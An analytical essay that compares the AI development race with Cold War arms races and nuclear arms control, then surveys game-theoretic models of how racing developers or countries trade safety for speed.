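The United States began the Manhattan Project because physicists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. But the German government decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from having a weapon. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because the original reason for it no longer applied, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb in July.

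By then the Manhattan Project had other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was still going on, some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and thousands of people wanted to finish what they had started. But the original fear of a German bomb had set the pace. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-run AI project, reports that several of the scientists later blamed the lack of caution largely on wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress. It cites the first test, in which the scientists accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere.

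American officials then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first one in August 1949. Spies had helped them, and the American monopoly lasted only four years even though the Manhattan Project was one of the most secret projects in history. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses the leaks from the project to argue that an American race to superintelligence could supply America's rivals with the research.

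### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) record what the American services had predicted a year earlier. The later figures below come from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a joint intelligence estimate from September of that year.

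| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs ready to launch | 1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, made in 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, made in 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, made in 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The actual number in 1961 was apparently four. That figure comes from Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, so it deserves some caution, but even the joint estimate included the possibility that the Soviets could fire only "a token ICBM salvo". The CIA's estimate was too high by a factor of at least six, and the United States had been ahead all along.

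*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA-sponsored history by Bird and Bird, lists Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis and Khrushchev's boasting among the reasons the United States overestimated Soviet bomber and missile forces. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. British analysts with much the same raw intelligence came closer to the truth about the ICBMs, so the Americans' assumptions must have caused some of the error. In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA conceded that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but denied that they had caused it, and blamed the shock of Soviet successes instead.

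Bird and Bird say that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Spy planes, satellites, human agents and intercepted signals had corrected the overestimate of Soviet missiles by late 1961, but by then the programmes had contractors and budgets. The Soviet force did grow afterwards, reaching between 205 and 235 launchers in mid-1964, according to a later estimate published by the State Department. The American build-up may not fully explain this growth, since American analysts believed even in 1961 that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred ICBMs anyway.

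Khrushchev's bluff may have hurt the Soviet Union more than the truth would have, because it encouraged an American build-up that left the Soviets further behind. They did have 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. Many historians think Khrushchev put such missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet shortage of ICBMs.

### Do arms races lead to war?

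The Cuban crisis ended without a war, and political scientists disagree about how much danger arms races add in general. In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. His definition of an arms race rules out current AI spending.

Critics objected that Wallace had split the two world wars into many pairs of countries, so most of the wars in his data came from just two events. In 1983 Paul Diehl combined such disputes and measured military build-ups differently. In his data, about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them. Some later studies found that arms races made war more likely, but the link was much weaker than the one Wallace had found.

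Even a strong correlation between arms races and wars would not show that the races cause the wars. Governments buy weapons when they expect to fight, and a quarrel over territory can produce both the arms race and the war. Researchers can't assign countries to arms races at random, and there are too few great-power wars to separate the causes statistically. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany competed for years to build battleships, but Britain had largely won by 1912, and the war began with a crisis in the Balkans. But German leaders also worried in 1914 that Russia's growing army would soon be too strong to beat, which gave them a reason to fight early. With superintelligence, people worry most that a state will attack for the same reason, which could happen even if arms races don't cause wars on average.

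The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that many arms races wasted money and made war more likely. But he also argues that a state that only wants security may still need to race, for example when attack is easier than defence.

### How rivals agreed to limits

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority and give up its bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. Neither country would take the first risk, and the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, would have had to accept inspections while the United States kept its own.

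Later agreements required less trust. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspectors on the ground. In 1972 the two countries froze the number of missile launchers each had. By then neither was far ahead, and each could count the other's launchers from space with the same kind of satellites that had helped end the missile gap. But the agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides added thousands more. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles introduced inspectors on the ground.

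The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Without checks, states can break an agreement undetected, and checking compliance with an AI agreement is a hard problem.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes could be developed. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits, which would bind its competitors too. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because no government thought these chemicals would decide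 which country dominated the world.

### How well the comparison fits AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Many still think it could include an arms race in military AI, and they find the nuclear experience useful for thinking about strategy under great danger. Most of the differences between AI and missiles make a race more dangerous in some ways and less dangerous in others.

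The private companies that build AI models answer to customers and courts, whereas people living near the Mayak nuclear plant have been suing the Russian government since the early 2000s with little success. But NASA could ground every American astronaut until it had fixed the Apollo capsule, while an AI company that stops to fix a model can't stop its competitors. Its pause therefore hurts the company more and protects the public less than NASA's did.

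AI methods spread faster than nuclear bomb designs did, which weakens the reason to race but shortens any lead that a careful developer could use for safety work. An agreement would also have to cover more countries and companies.

Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, even though missiles are large and stand in fixed places. AI is harder to count, as Rendall and colleagues stress. Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which recommends that any government-run project spend heavily on intelligence about China's true progress. However, anyone can try out a released model, which Americans could not do with Soviet missiles. The worst misjudgements are therefore likely to be about models that developers have not released.

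In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage could keep every country from making a bid for dominance, much as the threat of retaliation has helped prevent nuclear war. Uncertainty about a rival's progress weakens this idea, because a government might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Rendall and colleagues warn that decades without nuclear war have led people to act as if deterrence will always work. The Senate committee had found similar complacency at NASA after years of flights in pure oxygen without a fire.

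Finally, the civilian uses that give developers a commercial reason to be careful also make AI hard to give up. Nuclear technology had civilian uses too, but a government could scrap warheads without cutting off anyone's electricity. Refrigerators work about as well with a substitute coolant, but nobody has yet found a substitute for a highly capable AI model that offers the same benefits without the risks.

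## Models in which each competitor chooses its level of safety once

Game theorists can change the conditions of a race and work out how the outcome would differ, which historians can't do with real cases such as the missile gap. They assign values to victory, defeat and catastrophe for each competitor, then work out what a rational competitor would do. In the simplest models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, without seeing the others' choices, and can't react later. The usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no competitor can gain by changing only its own.

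### One race, three games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries trying to build AGI. The first to succeed receives a payoff A, and the other receives B, which is usually smaller. Each country either restrains itself or races by moving resources from safety to speed. If only one races, the other's chance of coming first falls from one half to x. If either races, both lose c because of the added danger.

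If A = 10, B = 2 and x = ¼, two careful countries can each expect 6, halfway between 10 and 2. A country that races against a careful one can expect ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 − c = 8 − c, while the careful one can expect 4 − c. The table lists the first country's payoff before the second's.

| Choices | c = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | c = 3 (stag hunt) | c = 1 for one racer, 4 for two (chicken) |
|---|---|---|---|
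| Both restrain | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only the first races | 7, 3 | 5, 1 | 7, 3 |
| Only the second races | 3, 7 | 1, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Both race | 5, 5 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

When c is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 7 rather than 6 if the other does not race, and 5 rather than 3 if the other does. Both therefore race and get 5, although each would get 6 if neither raced. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at RAND, which also published this model.

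When c is 3, a country still does best to race if the other races, but it now prefers restraint if the other shows restraint. This makes the game a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. The two equilibria are for both countries to race or for both to show restraint, and an agreement to show restraint would hold as long as each side trusted the other to keep it.

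*Chicken* is named after the contest in which drivers head straight for each other to see who swerves. A race takes this form if two racers are much more dangerous than one. Each country then wants to race only if the other won't, so a government can benefit from announcing that nothing will stop it. If both governments do this and mean it, both get the worst outcome in the table. Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same with one racer or two, which rules out chicken, but they list this as a limitation of their model. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as the prisoner's dilemma and brinkmanship as chicken, though the same race can be either, depending on the payoffs.

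In the RAND model, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does when (½ − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side is the extra prize a country can expect from racing against a careful rival. When c is 3, raising A from 10 to 18 increases that extra prize from 2 to 4, which turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading a government that the prize is bigger than it thought could therefore undo a stable agreement.

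### How bad must a catastrophe be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, expresses the threshold as a probability. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. The winner of a race gains W and the loser loses the same amount, but with probability q the winner loses control of its AI and everyone loses D. Building it alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

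The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but Ash thinks that building an AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that holds back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. That threshold is too high if catastrophe would be worse than winning would be good.

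Ash's worry about being cheated is still serious. A worse defeat doesn't change the essay's threshold, but it raises the amount of trust an agreement needs. Suppose catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and q is 20%. A country should then pause if it is at least 44% sure that its rival will pause. If defeat is three times as bad as winning is good, the country needs to be 62% sure. If q is barely above 10%, it needs to be almost certain. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman also call the contest a trust dilemma, and they think cooperation is achievable. That depends heavily on inspections and intelligence, which these payoffs don't include.

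A simple model isolates the effect of hostility. A country's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (the Greek letter psi) is a *rivalry coefficient*. If racing adds 10 units to a country's capability, each country will race whatever ψ is, because its choice affects only its own capability. If ψ is 0.5, both end up 5 units better off, so there is no dilemma. Racing leaves them worse off only if ψ is above 1, which means that each minds the rival's progress more than it values the same amount of its own.

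The formula leaves out catastrophe. To include it, suppose each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by 3. With ψ still at 0.5, racing alone is worth 7, so both race, but they then gain 5 and lose 6. Even mildly hostile countries can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is shared.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer version of the two-by-two game to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each country's own interest. A country that races gets a boost in speed but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A country that pauses has no risk of causing one. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1. If there is a catastrophe, everyone loses C, which can be much more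 than 1. The more capable country usually wins, but the less capable one can win by luck because the technology is uncertain. The model represents this uncertainty as σ (sigma).

For two equally capable countries, the model gives two thresholds for C. With s = 0.85 as the safety level of a racer and B = (1 − s)/σ as its boost, a country should pause

- if its rival pauses and C is at least W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1;
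- even if its rival races, if C is at least sW(e^B − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The numbers come out as follows:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

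Below the lower threshold, both countries race. Between the two thresholds, they are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above the higher threshold, both pause without needing to trust each other. Uncertainty discourages racing because a country that can't be sure of winning has less reason to take the risk.

A gap in capability makes the countries behave differently. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that the laggard gains by racing. If C is 2, the leader pauses whatever happens, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". If C is above about 3.6, the laggard pauses too. So a large American lead could make the United States more careful and China more reckless, unless China feared catastrophe enough to pause too.

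The model makes the moratorium look more attractive by assuming that a country that pauses can still win, and that if both pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence with no risk of catastrophe. This is closer to a race with perfect safety than to a real moratorium, which would also delay the benefits, perhaps for a long time. The 15% is also shaky, because it is based on surveys of how likely AI is to turn out very badly, which did not cover how much of that risk a pause would remove.

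The countries' behaviour depends on the value of C that their leaders believe in, and Roussel and colleagues think this value is rising. They cite the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. Concern has probably grown, but signing a declaration is easy for a government, and the American plan to win the race came later.

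### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

A developer usually has more than two options, since it can test for a week, a month or a year. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose any level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Much of the later work builds on their model, which has these parts:

- There are n teams, and each draws its capability at random, with every value between 0 and μ (mu) equally likely.
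- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety doesn't matter.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

The last item defines *enmity*, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

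If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams are in the same position. In the symmetric equilibrium, they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. A win is worth s to the team, and a defeat by an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the extra chance of winning is worth εse/μ.
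3. The team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now less safe by ε. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n. This gives **s = μ/(ne)**, capped at 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and run an 80% risk, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous. If hostility (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, which eliminates the risk. In this model, halving hostility can therefore reduce risk as much as removing several competitors. Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts.

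### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 2, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| n = 5, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
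| n = 2, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| n = 5, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| n = 2, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing about their relative strength. A team that doesn't know where it stands has a fair chance of winning and doesn't want to spoil it by taking risks. Once a team learns that it is weak, it has little to lose from risky choices.

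When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety is s, the second team could match it by dropping its own safety to s − Δ. Doing so would be worth s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). It gives up only if letting the leader win is worth at least as much, so the leader's safety can be at most Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%.

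Whether public or private knowledge of teams' skill is more dangerous depends on how much skill matters. With private knowledge, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. With public knowledge, the winner takes large risks whenever the top two teams are close in skill. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls faster than the chance that the top two are close. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when knowledge is private, because they make it less likely that every team is weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

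In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. That is much less true now that anyone can test a rival's released models.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the model to two states and add luck. In Armstrong's version a team that is ahead by a hair always wins. Here the state with the better score wins with a probability that depends on *decisiveness*, m. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 88% of the time if m is 20. (Decisiveness is about who wins the race. A decisive advantage is about what the winner can do afterwards, which in this model belongs under enmity.)

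Risk generally rises with m, because cutting safety gains little when luck decides most of the outcome. The result about information also depends on m. In the main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge if m is above about 6, and safer if it is below. When a small lead is worth little, two states that know they are level can take much less risk, whereas a state that only suspects it is behind keeps taking risks. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

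Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four historical cases. In the missile gap, better information might have prevented a build-up. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and the Americans rushed to launch their own satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear programme and provoked no race. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and don't try to catch up. The cases fit, but they were easy to fit because there is only one for each combination of small or large gap and public or private knowledge. South Africa also had no obvious rival to race against.

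Public rankings put American and Chinese AI models almost level. If a small lead is likely to settle the race, publishing these rankings may encourage both sides to cut corners on safety. If luck still matters a lot, the rankings may calm a government that would otherwise imagine the worst. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and progress is predictable. Much of current AI development seems to fit this description, though surprises such as DeepSeek's R1 are a reason for doubt.

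### More developers, less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

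That agrees with the earlier model, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had described a milder limit, in which firms cut safety until winning is barely worth it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that firms keep racing because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about extinction while spending billions to go faster. It would also mean that their calls for regulation are sincere, because rules that bind every firm would relieve the pressure on each of them.

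Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom changes direction at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make the outcome safer, because each firm can invest in more safety as well as more speed. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry. This result is hard to apply directly to American export controls, since they restrict the firms of one country but not their rivals. The model also gives some support to Amodei's "race to the top". If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. A firm that can quietly drop the commitment later will have trouble convincing them.

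### What changes when the assumptions do

In most of these models, a single winner takes the main prize. If second place is nearly as good, the reason to race mostly disappears. Abraham and colleagues note that a follower may even do better than the leader by learning from the leader's work. In their formula, B is then larger than A, and restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. In Armstrong's model, teams also choose complete safety when enmity is low enough. The conclusion that rational countries must race therefore doesn't hold if leads are brief and ideas leak, as they did after OpenAI released o1.

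The models give different results when the loser's AI might also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the risk depend on a weighted average of both states' safety. Each state then benefits less from its own safety, so it invests less. With two fully hostile states, μ = 1, complete ignorance and no luck, weighting both states' safety equally raises the risk from 50% to 75%.

The philosophy teacher's game gives the opposite result. Suppose again that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that two AI systems built by rivals can each escape control independently. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of escape is below 10%. But above about 11%, each country prefers to pause even if the other builds, because a second AI would add a second chance of disaster. This leaves only a narrow range in which the game is a stag hunt and the countries need to trust each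 other to pause. The results differ because countries in this game can stay out of the race, while Emery-Xu's states are always in it and choose only how careful to be.

The assumption that safety always slows developers down is partly wrong for current AI, since some safety work also helps sales. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only k units in Armstrong's model, the equilibrium becomes s = μ/(kne). For two fully hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities, halving k removes the 50% risk. Safety methods that slow development less could thus reduce risk as much as a large improvement in relations between countries, without a treaty. Abraham and colleagues add that a reckless developer might cause small accidents, provoke a public backlash and end up slower. A country has no reason to race if racing doesn't make it more likely to finish first. But some precautions will always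 take time, such as waiting for test results, so these effects probably weaken the race to the bottom without ending it.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows the risk. If racing carried a 1.5% chance of catastrophe in Roussel's model instead of 15%, with the same gain in speed, the lower threshold for C would rise from 1.6 to about 25. Two governments that disagree only about the risk could therefore disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If one government thinks the risk is too low to justify holding back, it will race, and the other will usually want to race in response, however much it fears a catastrophe.

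Each side may also trust its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a government believes that its own AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's 30%. If the rival will build anyway and each side is equally likely to win, joining the race seems to lower the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. The rival may reason the same way with the numbers swapped. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this sort of reasoning the "Saviour's Trap", and it is attractive because people can follow it with good intentions.

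Two governments can agree about the risk of a disaster and still weigh it differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind a disaster less than democracies do, and show that a democracy facing such a rival would also lower its own level of safety. Their evidence that autocracies mind less comes from how democracies avoid casualties in war, a rather distant comparison.

Most of the models of states treat a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American president also competes with the other party in an election every four years, and may choose what wins votes over what suits the country in the long run. A commenter on the philosophy teacher's essay suggested that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might accept risks that the country as a whole would not. The bigger omission is that several companies build the AI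 systems. In Armstrong's model, the risk of disaster is 50% with two hostile competitors and 80% with five. Treating the United States and China as two players can therefore make the race look safer than it is.

Merging the companies into two national projects might reduce the risk only a little, because governments could well be more hostile to each other than companies are. If five developers with an enmity of 0.5 became two projects with an enmity of 1, and nobody knew how capable anyone was, the risk would fall from 60% to 50%.

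## Models in which competitors can speed up, slow down or make agreements

The teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of safety once, but real developers watch each other's releases and can change their plans. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so". Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement to slow down is very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard to reach.

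### Stopping where a rival can see it

In one model, two firms improve a technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still improving its technology, there is a *hazard*, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

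Suppose another month of development would add 3% to a firm's profit if its rival stood still. Continuing alone then benefits the firm only while the hazard is below 3% a month. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither continues past that point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and have no reason to continue, so it can stop without being left behind.

This no longer holds when firms are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. A firm that stops may then see its rival keep racing for a long time, so it gains little by stopping, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. With faster but still imperfect monitoring, the firms do eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, and they stop too late.

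Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is of a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, the firms always race until disaster, and if it is weak, two rational firms almost never do. In between, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and somewhat better monitoring can make the outcome worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first and so both are tempted to wait. Only very fast detection reverses this effect.

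### Pacing along a safety threshold

A developer that stops can usually start again. In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose any speed from zero to full at every moment. It has four parts:

- A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold marks the capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed.
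- The hazard is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, and positive above it. Both firms share it, whichever one causes it.
- Full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

*Pacing* here means moving along the threshold at speed g. To illustrate when firms will pace, we assume that a month of full-speed progress adds 3% to a firm's profit and takes 2% from its rival's, that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the hazard is constant above the threshold. These numbers are invented.

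| Hazard above the threshold | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% a month | Racing only |
| 0.5% to 1.5% a month | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1.5% a month | Pacing, because endless racing is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower limit is (1 − g)(α − β). If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains 1.5% a month from an extra half-month of progress and loses 1% to its rival's extra progress, so its profits grow 0.5% a month faster. When the hazard is smaller than that, both firms are better off racing and have no reason to agree to pace.

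The upper limit is (1 − g)α, the 1.5% of growth that a firm gives up each month when it slows down and its rival does not. Above this limit, a leading firm prefers to hold at the threshold for a while, even though its rival is catching up. Between the limits, a firm races if it expects its rival to race regardless, and paces if it expects its rival to pace in return. The threat of an endless race can then keep both firms pacing.

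Faster safety research lowers both limits. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, they would fall to 0.2% and 0.6%, because competitors would give up less by holding back. However, nobody in the model has to fund this research, so the model can't show whether rivals would.

### Hidden capabilities

AI companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it, so a firm can race in secret for that long. If developing safely means going at half speed, a firm that cheats under a six-month lag gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before anyone notices, and the rival may never catch up.

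Pacing agreements are most fragile when the danger seems mild, because they can then survive less secrecy. If the invented firms also discount future profits by 2% a month, the formula allows a lag of about 40 months when the hazard is 1% a month, but only about 7 months when it is 0.6%. Above 1.5%, pacing survives any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their model may understate the value of revealing this progress, because it includes only the hazard from deployed models, and an internal model could also cause a catastrophe.

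Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities can make a race riskier, but the teams in their model choose only once. When firms interact repeatedly, the same information lets each firm reward restraint and respond to cheating. A public ranking of models is of limited use for this because it doesn't show whether a rival is keeping a promise to slow down.

The players in both models are companies that maximise profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments can hide programmes for longer than companies that need to sell something. On the other hand, a government that cares about its citizens' lives has more to lose than profits, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

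### When a worse catastrophe deters nobody

In Fudenberg and Koh's work, more danger favours restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion, using a pre-emption model in which two countries are close to AGI and the first to deploy it takes the whole prize. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each country 200.

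A country that deploys has an expected payoff of ½ × 100 − ½ × 200 − 10 = −60. If it lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous system, its expected payoff is −100. Deploying is better by 40, even though it is expected to do harm. If the harm from a catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 200, the payoffs would be −960 and −1,000. The difference would still be 40, because each country suffers the same harm from a catastrophe whichever of them causes it.

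In this example, a country facing a rival deploys as soon as the prize is worth more than 20, while a country with no rival waits until it is worth 220. The paper calls the range between 20 and 220 the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes the region wider.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the rival deploying anyway. If waiting led the rival to wait too, the country would be comparing −60 with 0 and would hold back. Nuclear deterrence works this way, since a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The assumption that the rival will deploy anyway is plausible in the last weeks of a race against a determined opponent, but much less plausible years earlier, when a country still has time to respond if its rival slows down. In this model, monitoring can let a country take its time by proving that its rival is far from AGI, or make it rush by revealing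 that the rival is nearly there.

One remedy is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the loser about 48% of it would make each country as cautious as a planner who counted both countries' losses. But the winner would have to keep that promise after gaining the power to break it.

### Why competing companies go so fast

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the reasons for racing. The model covers a "takeoff", the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose how much compute to devote to capabilities research. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slower development allows more time to accumulate safety knowledge but also prolongs exposure to dangerous models.

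The companies go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of commercial leadership at its rivals' expense (the *prize effect*). Each company also weighs only its own losses from a catastrophe, although it raises the danger for all three (the *hazard effect*).

Gan measures the hazard effect and the prize effect by calculating how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard, added up over the whole takeoff, to be worth accepting. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.0025, which reflects only impatience. For a racing company, it is about 0.083, of which the hazard effect contributes 0.005 and the prize effect 0.075.

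| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

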